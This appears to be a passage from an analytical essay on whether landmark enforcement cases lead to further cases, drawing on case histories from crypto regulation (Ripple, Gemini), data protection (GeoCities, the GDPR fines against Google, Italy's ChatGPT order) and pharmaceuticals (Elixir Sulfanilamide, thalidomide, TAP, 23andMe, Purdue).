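In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions, but not when it sold the token to anonymous buyers on exchanges. The SEC brought 30% fewer crypto cases in 2024, as the precedent theory would predict after a partial defeat. The ruling may not explain the fall, because another judge declined to follow Torres's distinction in the Terra case weeks later, and the SEC appealed the Ripple ruling. Cornerstone Research's *Enforcement during Gensler administration was considerably higher than during the previous administration* (2025) also found that half of the 2024 cases came in September and October, the end of the SEC's fiscal year and the last weeks before the election.

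### Regulation by enforcement

The Ripple ruling added to the dispute over regulation by enforcement. Critics argued that crypto firms could not know which tokens were securities until the SEC sued someone. A published rule would have given firms notice and a chance to comment, whereas a settlement is negotiated privately and other firms have to interpret it. In 2022 the exchange Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for digital assets. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 an appeals court ordered it to explain the refusal properly.

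The SEC's defenders replied that the law was old and well known. Since 1946 the Supreme Court has defined an investment contract broadly enough to cover unfamiliar schemes, and in 1947 it confirmed that agencies may develop the law through cases as well as rules. The DAO report had given public warning, and judges had sided with the SEC against the token sellers Telegram and Kik in 2020. Detailed rules also take years to write, and people can evade them by designing products the rules don't cover.

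The defenders have the stronger argument about what the law allows, but the critics have the stronger one about what firms could predict. Judge Torres and the judge in the Terra case ruled differently on exchange sales within weeks of each other, so a company could have taken good legal advice and still been wrong. Firms had less trouble predicting the law on spoofing because Congress had banned it by name. Coscia still had some reason to complain, because he made his trades in 2011 and the CFTC didn't publish its guidance until 2013.

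Regulation by enforcement also affects how to interpret a run of cases. Each case settles only its own facts, so an agency that makes its rules this way needs several, and later cases are part of how it makes them. The Ripple ruling depended on how the tokens were sold, so the SEC had to bring or continue other suits to get rulings on other methods of sale.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

The SEC's new leadership dropped several pending crypto suits in early 2025, including the one against Coinbase. Chernin, in *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, reports 13 new crypto actions that year, five of them before Gensler left on 20 January. The other eight came during the rest of the year, a yearly rate of about 8.5, or roughly a quarter of the 2024 total. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*, the 2025 total was the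 lowest since 2017, the year of the DAO report.

Monetary penalties fell even more steeply, to $142 million, less than 3% of the 2024 figure. That comparison overstates the change, because most of the 2024 total came from a single settlement with the company behind Terra.

Other explanations for the fall are weaker. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) attributes the wider drop in SEC cases partly to the usual slowdown in a transition year and to a smaller workforce. Those pressures affected every subject, but crypto cases fell by 60% in 2025, while the SEC's total fell by 22% in the fiscal year. A staff shortage also does not explain well why the SEC abandoned suits already in court. The crypto market was still active, with Bitcoin reaching a record price above $120,000 in October 2025, and enforcement had increased during the 2017 boom.

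The SEC sharply criticised its previous leadership's priorities when it published its fiscal 2025 results, according to Debevoise's *SEC's Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026). The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on corporate liability, traced the more restrained approach to the top of the administration. The change in leadership is a more plausible explanation for the decline in enforcement than precedent, publicity or the amount of misconduct. Any effect the DAO report or the Ripple suit had on the SEC's priorities was too weak to survive a change of president.

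The CFTC went further and tried to undo its finished case against Gemini, a crypto exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss. The agency had sued in June 2022, accusing Gemini of misleading CFTC staff in 2017, when they were reviewing a proposed Bitcoin futures contract priced from an auction on Gemini's platform. Gemini settled in January 2025, shortly before trial, without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid $5 million and accepted a permanent injunction against misleading the agency.

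In May 2026 the CFTC joined Gemini in asking the court to lift the parts of the order still in effect, and said that it should never have filed the complaint (CFTC, 2026). An internal review found that the case had relied largely on a whistleblower known to lack credibility, and that a commissioner had not received the supporting evidence requested before the vote. The motion also accused staff of delaying a Gemini affiliate's application to run an exchange in order to force a settlement, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and Gemini Jointly Move to Vacate $5 Million Consent Order*.

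Most of these findings concern how staff handled this one case, and if they are right, an impartial regulator might have reached the same conclusion. But the CFTC also cited changes in federal policy on digital assets. The motion relied on President Trump's 2025 executive order on the subject and on a DOJ directive titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". The agency's choice to review this old case also fits the wider retreat from crypto enforcement.

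Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused the request on 15 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Gemini's $5 Million CFTC Consent Order in Force* (2026), he reasoned that learning more about facts that already existed when the parties settled is not a significant change in circumstances. Gemini had also defended itself for nearly three years before it settled. Torres had similarly refused in 2025 when the SEC and Ripple jointly asked to reduce a $125 million penalty to $50 million and lift an injunction. The two sides then dropped their appeals, and the original judgment stood.

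New leaders could therefore stop bringing crypto cases within weeks and abandon pending suits, but they could not easily undo judgments. The Ripple and Gemini orders remain in force, and later leaders can still rely on the Ripple ruling if they want to bring similar cases.

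## Case histories from data protection

A new president could end a run of crypto cases because one agency brought most of them. In Europe, by contrast, about 30 independent national authorities apply the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. Because they share a law and often deal with the same company, the dates on which they began work help show who followed whom. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and much of its privacy enforcement grew out of one agency's settlements.

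### GeoCities and law made by settlement

In August 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its first internet privacy case. GeoCities hosted personal home pages for more than 2 million members, and its registration form asked for optional details such as income, education and marital status. The agency alleged that GeoCities promised not to release these details without permission, then disclosed them to marketers. It also alleged that GeoCities claimed to run a children's club when volunteers ran it and kept the children's data. GeoCities settled by agreeing to post a clear privacy notice and to obtain parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under.

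Jodie Bernstein, who directed the FTC's consumer protection work, called the case "a message to all Internet marketers". When the FTC made the order final in February 1999, Commissioner Orson Swindle voted for it but cautioned that his vote did not imply support for imposing the same terms on other websites.

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that FTC settlements came to work as a body of law, although courts had ruled on hardly any of them. Lawyers and privacy officers at other companies read the terms of each new settlement for clues to what the agency would accept, and the standards gradually became specific enough to resemble rules.

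The FTC had few other ways to make rules. *Internet Privacy*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, explains that the FTC could not fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The procedure for writing general rules on such practices was so cumbersome that the agency had issued none through it since 1980. Once a company signs a settlement, however, the FTC can seek penalties for each breach of the order, $11,000 apiece at the time of the GeoCities case. The agency therefore gains more from a second case against the same company than from the first. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking the terms.

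Critics dispute the comparison between FTC settlements and common law. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* urges the agency to move closer to a true common law approach. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons, whereas a company may settle even when the agency's case is weak, to avoid the expense of fighting it. That is a good objection to the quality of the rules, but agency staff can still use a settlement as a template.

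If GeoCities did provide a template, the FTC's privacy caseload still grew slowly. Solove and Hartzog count just over 170 privacy complaints by the FTC from 1997 to early 2014, with nine in 2002 and 24 in 2012. That increase of about 10% a year is too gradual to look like an enforcement wave. *Beware* (2000), a warning to companies with websites from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, described two recent cases almost a year and a half after the GeoCities announcement. GAO later counted 101 internet privacy actions over roughly the decade to 2018, but its definition is narrower than Solove and Hartzog's, so the two counts cannot be combined to show whether growth continued.

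The FTC's interest in the subject also predates the case. In 1995, Congress urged the agency to look at consumer privacy. Three weeks before the GeoCities announcement, its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, testified that it preferred to let websites regulate themselves, and he repeated that position a year later. The FTC did not ask Congress for a general online privacy law until 2000. Congress had already passed a law on children's online privacy in October 1998, between the settlement and the final order, and the FTC added a clause to the order to fit that law.

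GeoCities may still have indirectly increased the number of companies the FTC could later pursue. The FTC's main legal theory was deception, so it could usually act only against a company that had broken a promise. Solove and Hartzog cite an estimate that 2% of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, while virtually all the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001. Each new notice was a promise the agency could enforce. The case probably encouraged some of them, but Solove and Hartzog also cite research that credits the FTC's threat to recommend legislation. Since the web was also growing quickly, one would expect a steady rise in privacy cases even without GeoCities.

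### The Portuguese hospital and the Google fine

European lawyers remember the Google case as the start of serious GDPR enforcement, but regulators had issued fines before it. In July 2018 Portugal's authority fined a hospital in Barreiro, near Lisbon, €400,000 for giving too many people access to patient records. The hospital had 985 active accounts with a doctor's level of access and only 296 doctors. On 21 January 2019 France's CNIL fined Google €50 million because the company had not explained clearly how it used people's data and had not obtained valid consent for personalised advertising. The law firm DLA Piper counted 91 GDPR fines across Europe by the end of that month.

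Few people outside Portugal cite the hospital case, although loose access controls are a far more common problem than Google's account settings. The CNIL's fine against Google was 125 times as large, and Google was well known worldwide. The hospital case came first, but technology companies rather than hospitals drew the attention and the large fines in the following years.

The later fines did not need the French example, however, because many of them began with complaints from the same few days. The advocacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained about Google on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and the French group La Quadrature du Net followed three days later on behalf of about 10,000 people. Both groups complained about other companies at the same time:

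| Complaints filed in May 2018 | Authority that decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| noyb and La Quadrature du Net against Google | France | €50 million, January 2019 |
| La Quadrature du Net against Amazon | Luxembourg | €746 million, July 2021 |
| noyb against Facebook and Instagram | Ireland | €390 million in total, January 2023 |

The French, Luxembourg and Irish cases came from one campaign of complaints, which the three authorities worked through at different speeds. The French case looks like a landmark because its fine came first and larger cases followed in Luxembourg and Ireland. That fine may have encouraged the other two authorities to set higher amounts, but it cannot have drawn their attention to the companies, because the complaints had already been filed.

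The lag can be even longer. In September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million over location data, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*. The fine followed complaints that European consumer groups made in November 2018, two months before the French fine. A study covering only the two or three years after the first large case would miss the Irish fine, while one covering eight years might count it as a consequence of that case, even though the complaints came first.

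Yearly totals are also a poor guide to whether the Google fine led to a wave of others. By DLA Piper's tally, European authorities imposed about €159 million in GDPR fines in the year to January 2021 and nearly €1.1 billion in the following year. The fines against Amazon and WhatsApp made up almost nine-tenths of the second total. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Luxembourg court annulled the Amazon fine in March 2026 because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the rules.

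The French case clearly affected who investigated Google next. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a main establishment in the EU answers to that country's data protection authority for cross-border processing. The CNIL could act in 2019 because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the processing in question. Google had already arranged for its Irish company to take over responsibility for European users on 22 January 2019, the day after the fine, and the Irish authority then became responsible for new GDPR complaints of this kind. The CNIL kept pursuing Google under the separate law on cookies, which the one-stop-shop does not cover, and fined it €100 million in December 2020, a year before the penalty over "reject" buttons.

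Nobody appears to have tested GDPR fines for clustering, or for spread between countries, in the way that Choi, Karpoff and colleagues tested American accounting cases. Statistical work has concentrated on other features. *The GDPR enforcement fines at glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2022) examined which articles of the law authorities cited and tried to predict the size of the fines. The country that imposed a fine predicted its size better than the article cited. Lasting national differences would complicate any test for spread, because a country that fines often will tend to have fined recently whenever another country acts. Researchers would also need to know when authorities opened each case, and authorities do not publish those dates consistently.

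### One set of complaints about Google Analytics

The rulings on Google Analytics, a tool that website owners use to count and study their visitors, look even more like imitation. In January 2022, Austria's data protection authority published a decision that a website's use of the tool broke the GDPR. The French authority reached the same view in February and the Italian one in June, and headlines presented each ruling as prompted by the one before.

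On 16 July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States, in a judgment known as *Schrems II*. Companies mostly continued the transfers. In response, Max Schrems's privacy group searched the code of major websites in each member state for Google and Facebook tools, as Fortune (2020) reported. On 17 August it filed 101 identical complaints with 30 authorities, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *EDPB Creates Taskforces on Complaints and Supplementary Measures for Data Transfers* (2020).

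The authorities started to coordinate within weeks. On 2 September, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, decided to create a task force to keep their handling of the complaints consistent. So by the time the Austrian authority ruled, the others had held the same complaint for 16 months and had discussed it together for most of that time. noyb's *Austrian DSB* (2022) announced the Austrian decision as the first of the 101 and predicted similar ones in most member states because the authorities had coordinated their response.

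Austria issued its ruling on 22 December 2021, but the public learned of it on 13 January 2022, as DataGuidance's *Austria* (2022) records. About a week before that publication, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had reached a similar decision in a complaint against the European Parliament. Austria's decision was therefore the first to be made but the second to become public, and the Supervisor could not have copied it from press reports.

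EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the supervisory authorities* (2023) sets out the task force's results. Its members had agreed, for example, that masking a visitor's internet address does not help if it happens only after the full data has reached the United States. A shared cause and a shared legal analysis produced consistent rulings. By 28 March 2023, after 31 months, authorities in Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Spain, Finland, France, Hungary and Italy had issued decisions, but the other 22 that had received the complaints had not.

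Some of the missing decisions are a sign of compliance. Spain and Luxembourg closed complaints without ruling on Google Analytics because the websites had stopped using it, as noyb noted in 2022. The Austrian decision may have had its own influence here, because website owners who read about it could remove the tool before their regulator ruled. As with the workplaces near a publicised fine, firms' reactions would then reduce the number of later cases.

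Imitation can't be ruled out. Authorities that share drafts and arguments in a task force influence one another long before any of them publishes, and the Austrian staff may have done more of the work than most. But that influence came through a group that was created because of the complaints. Even without the Austrian ruling, the French and Italian authorities would have had the complaints, the common position and the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schrems II*. None of the authorities would have had much to decide if the Court had not given that judgment. New cases also depended on it, and most further complaints of this kind lost their legal basis in July 2023, when the European Commission approved a new arrangement for transfers to certified American companies.

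### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's action against OpenAI is the best European candidate for a first case that influenced other regulators. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Most of the dates in this case history come from the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later heard OpenAI's challenge.

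| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug shows some users the titles of other users' conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its urgent order |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante agrees to suspend the order on conditions |
| 13 April 2023 | The EDPB creates a ChatGPT task force |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns in Italy |
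| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of alleged violations |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU base |
| May 2024 | The task force publishes preliminary views |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and announces it on 20 December |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine in return for a guarantee |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

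For four months after ChatGPT launched, no European authority took formal action against it. The EDPB set up a task force within about two weeks of the Italian order, noting in its announcement that its members had just discussed the Italian action. Spain opened an inquiry the same day. The Cross-Border Data Forum's review also lists France, which had received at least five complaints, and several German state authorities. Poland followed in September 2023, after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life.

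The bug is a poor candidate for the common cause of this sequence, because every authority could read about it on or soon after 20 March, but only the Garante acted on the news before the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante opened its inquiry on its own initiative after press reports. The spread of ChatGPT is a stronger rival explanation. Tens of millions of people were using the product, complaints were arriving, and authorities have to deal with the GDPR complaints they receive. This would explain the Polish inquiry and a noyb complaint in Austria in April 2024 without any Italian influence. Most likely, the order brought forward inquiries that several authorities would have opened within the year, and led them to coordinate sooner.

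In February 2023, eight weeks before its ChatGPT order, the Garante issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot. The Replika order has a better claim to be the first action of its kind against a generative chatbot in Europe, but a European task force followed only the ChatGPT order. Both cases involved the same authority, law and urgent procedure, so the response probably differed because of how many people in other countries used each product.

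The order's effects on ChatGPT are easier to establish. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and introduced an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum also credits pressure from the authorities with helping to persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe. But OpenAI told the court that it had formed its Irish company six days before the order, which limits that claim. The order may have hurried later steps, such as giving the subsidiary enough responsibility that Ireland would recognise it.

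### One fine, annulled

The inquiries elsewhere would add almost nothing to a count of cases. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch. According to a recollection in the Cross-Border Data Forum review, an official from another member state announced shortly after the Italian fine that its own decision was ready and would appear imminently, but it did not appear.

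The one-stop-shop probably explains much of the silence. After Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, other authorities sent their files to Ireland, according to the Rome judgment. The Garante sent only part of its own. It explained in its December 2024 release, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (Garante Privacy, 2024), that Ireland would pursue any violations that had continued after OpenAI opened its European headquarters. The Garante fined OpenAI for the violations it considered complete before then, including the failure to report the March 2023 bug and the lack of a legal basis for training.

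Judge Damiana Colla rejected the distinction. Under EU guidance from 2019, if a company sets up its main EU establishment during an inquiry, the inquiry moves to that country's authority, unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but did not decide until November, more than eight months after it had lost the power to do so. The judge also thought it backwards to settle which authority is competent by first deciding whether each violation had ended. She did not rule on OpenAI's other nine arguments, so the court neither cleared the company nor confirmed the findings against it. The full reasoning became public on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

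The ruling was at first instance, and the Garante could still appeal. In March 2026 the authority said it would need to see the reasoning before considering an appeal. If the judgment stands, a company facing a first case from one national authority can lawfully move later regulatory attention to another, as Google could in 2019, provided it acts before the decision. What happens next then depends more on the Irish regulator's workload than on the first authority's intentions.

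The Garante has kept pursuing AI cases despite its defeat in court. At the start of 2025, weeks after it announced the OpenAI fine, it restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and in October it restricted Clothoff, a tool that makes fake nude images from photographs. That year it also suspended a face recognition system at Milan's Linate airport, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. On 9 July 2026, almost four months after the annulment, it imposed a €158,000 fine on the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

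The precedent theory predicts that an agency turns elsewhere after losing. That prediction fails here, but the test is a weak one, because staff had probably done most of the work on Character.AI before March 2026 and the Rome court ruled only on jurisdiction, leaving the Garante's reading of the law on chatbots intact. One violation in the new case was the company's late appointment of an EU representative, a duty that applies only to companies with no establishment there. Character.AI therefore had no Irish authority to turn to under the one-stop-shop.

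## Case histories from pharmaceuticals and medical products

When the Italian authority first acted against a chatbot, it could apply an existing general data protection law. American drug regulators have sometimes had to act without a suitable law. Congress rewrote the rules for selling medicines after two drug disasters, one in 1937 and one that came to light in 1961. Only the first involved an enforcement case.

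### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the wrong word on a label

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, because the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety tests. More than 100 people in 15 states died that September and October, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

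The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the search with saving as many as 4,000 lives, which is about right if the recovered elixir was as deadly as the six gallons people drank. The deaths caused the FDA to shift its attention to this one product, and the legal case was only a means of getting the bottles back.

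The case consisted of 25 seizures for misbranding. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, but it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to seize it. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The agency could use that charge against another poisonous drug only if that drug's label was also wrong.

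Campbell used this weakness to argue for a stronger law. A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Posner thought a lost case could occasionally be useful by showing legislators a gap in the law. The elixir seizures showed them such a gap even though the FDA had won.

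The disaster also led Congress to add a section to the bill requiring companies to prove a new drug safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents* describes how this shifted the FDA's work from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs to increasingly evaluating new ones. The lasting change in the agency's attention came from this statute.

Without the elixir, Congress would probably still have replaced the 1906 Act eventually, since Ballentine reports that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but the new law might not have included the section on new drugs. Harm alone had not moved the bill. Campbell pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been causing deaths and blindness for years. The elixir was a much clearer focusing event because its victims died within weeks of one another and all the deaths traced back to one product.

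### Thalidomide and a law without a penalty

The 1938 Act gave the FDA the power it used against thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in many countries took for morning sickness. The American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, a recently hired FDA medical officer, doubted the company's safety data and kept asking for more.

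By late 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

In July 1962 newspapers reported Kelsey's part in keeping thalidomide off the American market, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments before the end of the year. No American regulator had fined or prosecuted anyone over the drug, so Congress was not responding to an enforcement case. The harm abroad and the blocked approval at home had the effect often attributed to a landmark case.

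Thalidomide affected the timing of the 1962 law more than its contents. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* says the amendments required companies to show substantial evidence that a new drug works. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and the FDA had just used the 1938 Act to keep an unsafe drug off the market. The Clinical Times' *Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments*, an anonymous source, says Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted to reform the industry since the late 1950s because of its prices and lack of competition. Ballentine describes the 1962 law as a pending bill that Congress finally enacted. Clarke's suggestion that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen is therefore doubtful, though the bill might not have passed without the publicity about Kelsey.

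In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster created the urgency to pass a law, and most of the text came from a bill that was already pending. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, which close before anyone can draft a law from scratch. But two successes don't prove that reform requires a pending bill, because the histories people remember are those that ended in a law. A proper test would also need disasters that happened when no bill was pending. The 1938 bill shows that a pending bill isn't sufficient, since it had failed to pass for five years.

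### Whistleblowers and the marketing settlements

Prosecutors brought the marketing cases that began in 2001 under an existing law, the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Congress strengthened these whistleblower suits in 1986, according to *TAP Pharmaceutical fraud case*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office.

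A whistleblower files a sealed complaint, and the DOJ investigates and decides whether to take over the suit. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for every false claim, and the whistleblower generally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. The DOJ takes over only the first complaint about a given fraud, or a later one with new information (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011, *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*), so an insider who waits may get nothing.

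Douglas Durand, a former vice president of sales at TAP Pharmaceutical Products, filed such a suit in 1996. TAP sold Lupron, a prostate cancer drug that urologists bought and injected into patients. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, reimbursed the urologists based on an average wholesale price that TAP reported. The government alleged that TAP reported a price well above what doctors paid and then promoted the difference to them as profit. If TAP reported a price of $500 and sold the drug for $350, for example, a doctor could make $150 on each dose. Doctors also billed Medicare for free samples.

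In October 2001, TAP agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay $875 million, according to the Department of Justice's *TAP Pharmaceutical Products Inc. and Seven Others Charged with Health Care Crimes* (2001). Durand and two other whistleblowers shared about $95 million.

The second landmark case concerned off-label promotion, the marketing of a drug for uses the FDA has not approved. The FDA had approved Neurontin in 1993 only as an additional treatment for epilepsy, but Warner-Lambert promoted it for pain and psychiatric conditions. Companies may not promote drugs for unapproved uses, although doctors may prescribe them for those uses. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, generally does not pay for off-label uses that are not medically accepted. The government could therefore argue that by encouraging such prescriptions, a company was causing false claims to Medicaid.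 In May 2004, Warner-Lambert agreed to pay $430 million.

David Franklin, a former Warner-Lambert employee, filed the Neurontin suit in late 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer to Plead Guilty to Illegal Marketing*. The later TAP settlement therefore cannot have prompted it. Both cases resulted from the 1986 amendments, and probably also from aggressive marketing across the industry. When the TAP case was announced, the health department's inspector general said the industry had come under increasing scrutiny in recent years.

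According to the news report *TAP agrees to settlement worth $875 million*, all sides in 2001 expected a flurry of similar settlements. The table below tests that prediction by grouping the yearly counts of settlements with drug manufacturers from *Thirty-One Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Abrams and Wolfe, 2024), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

| Period | Federal, from whistleblowers | Other federal | State | Total |
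|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 2002–2005 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 28 |
| 2006–2009 | 15 | 16 | 55 | 86 |
| 2010–2013 | 42 | 14 | 147 | 203 |
| 2014–2017 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 77 |
| 2018–2021 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 70 |

The flurry of federal settlements took about a decade to peak. The number of settlements rose by 34 between 2002–2005 and 2010–2013, and whistleblower suits accounted for 33 of that increase. If the DOJ had simply decided to give drug marketing more attention, the number of federal cases from other sources should have grown too, but it barely changed.

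The whistleblowers' reward could have caused this growth. After an insider at one company receives a share of $95 million, insiders at others have a strong reason to file. TAP's case took about five years from filing to settlement and Neurontin's more than seven, so suits that TAP's settlement prompted in late 2001 would mostly have settled between late 2006 and 2009. The largest increase came a little later, in 2010, with 16 whistleblower settlements. Later settlements had also made the rewards better known by then. But filing dates would be better evidence than settlement dates, because insiders may have filed many of the sealed complaints before October 2001.

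Most of these insiders worked in the companies' sales operations. Kesselheim and colleagues examined 41 complaints in 18 off-label cases and found that 71% of the 55 whistleblowers were sales representatives. Another 20% were sales or accounting managers, and the rest were doctors outside the companies. Three of the cases settled between 2004 and 2006, and six settled in 2010 alone.

The state settlements grew even more, but only 18 of the 268 that Abrams and Wolfe counted came from whistleblowers. The states had their own money at stake, and 15 of them recovered more from drug companies than they had spent on all their Medicaid fraud enforcement over roughly the same years. Louisiana reached 55 settlements. Most of the growth came from claims that companies had overcharged Medicaid, mainly by inflating prices as TAP had done. Settlements that involved overcharging government programmes rose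 from 16 in 2008 to 41 in 2013, then fell to five the next year.

Changes to the payment formula help explain why this litigation lasted so long and then stopped. TAP's settlement required it to report its true average sales prices, and a 2003 law then based Medicare's payments for such drugs on average sales prices. Tenpas, a senior DOJ official, testified in *Allegations of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in Pharmaceutical Pricing* (2007) that Medicaid remained vulnerable. Abrams and Wolfe think the decline in litigation after 2013 probably reflects a later federal decision that Medicaid should pay what drugs actually cost to acquire. They also mention limited state budgets, the growth of opioid cases, and new laws that stopped some states from hiring outside lawyers.

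These counts come from government press releases and exclude settlements below $1 million before July 2012. Including smaller settlements from that date exaggerates the rise in 2012 and 2013 but cannot explain the fall that followed.

The DOJ charged TAP employees as well as the company, and the employees' trial ended in acquittals. The number of settlements with companies nevertheless kept rising. In *The TAP Pharmaceutical Acquittals*, Tarun (2005) explains that TAP had settled in order to survive and keep selling Lupron. A drug company that depends on sales to government programmes may not be able to risk a trial even if it would probably win, so a jury's verdict has little effect on whether the next company settles.

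These settlements don't seem to have deterred the largest companies much. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, accepted a compliance programme in the Neurontin settlement. Five years later it agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the marketing of several other drugs. It reached 15 federal settlements between 1991 and 2021. Off-label cases have since become rare. Abrams and Wolfe cannot tell whether companies have learned to avoid the charge or the government has stopped pursuing it.

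### 23andMe and the route to approval

In November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its Personal Genome Service, a saliva test sold directly to consumers. The company advertised reports on 254 diseases and conditions, which in the FDA's view made the test a medical device that 23andMe had no permission to sell.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) raised concerns about possible harm but named no injured customer. A woman whose result wrongly showed a high risk of breast cancer might have unnecessary surgery, and a patient might change a dose of the blood thinner warfarin without asking a doctor.

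The FDA had been dealing with 23andMe for more than four years when it told the company to halt marketing. Since July 2009, FDA staff had held more than 14 meetings with the company and exchanged hundreds of emails. 23andMe had applied for clearance in 2012 but did not supply the information the FDA asked for. The agency had heard nothing from the company since May 2013, and 23andMe had meanwhile started advertising on television. AJMC's *FDA Tells Direct to Consumer Genetic Testing Company to Halt Marketing* also cites July 2010 testimony to Congress about misleading consumer genetic tests.

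The FDA had told the company how to comply before it sent the letter. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. A class III device needs full approval before sale, while a company can usually sell a class II device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of device has no such equivalent, so it starts in class III unless the FDA agrees to a lower class through de novo classification. In the letter, the FDA reminded 23andMe that its staff had proposed labelling changes that could make some of the product's uses eligible for de novo classification.

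23andMe says it stopped selling health reports and offered only ancestry reports and raw data until October 2015. In February 2015 the FDA authorised its test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The agency also put carrier tests as a group into class II and planned to exempt them from review before sale, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *23andMe works with FDA, bets on science* (2015).

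The FDA could have used the same legal argument against any company that sold unauthorised health tests. By making carrier tests easier to sell legally, it removed much of the need for further cases. Anyone who counted only enforcement actions would find one letter and conclude that the FDA then lost interest, although it had spent years on the subject and went on to write rules for a whole group of products.

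The letter seems to have changed 23andMe more than the FDA. Anne Wojcicki, the company's chief executive, said in 2015 that it had revamped how it dealt with the agency. 23andMe could do this because the FDA would accept a validated test. Massengill had no such option, since the agency could not have approved any version of a medicine dissolved in antifreeze.

### Purdue's guilty plea in 2007

In May 2007 Purdue Frederick, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead. Its sales staff had told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers, though the company had no research to support this. Prescriptions rose from about 300,000 in 1996 to nearly 6 million in 2001. Purdue and three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc.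 and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007).

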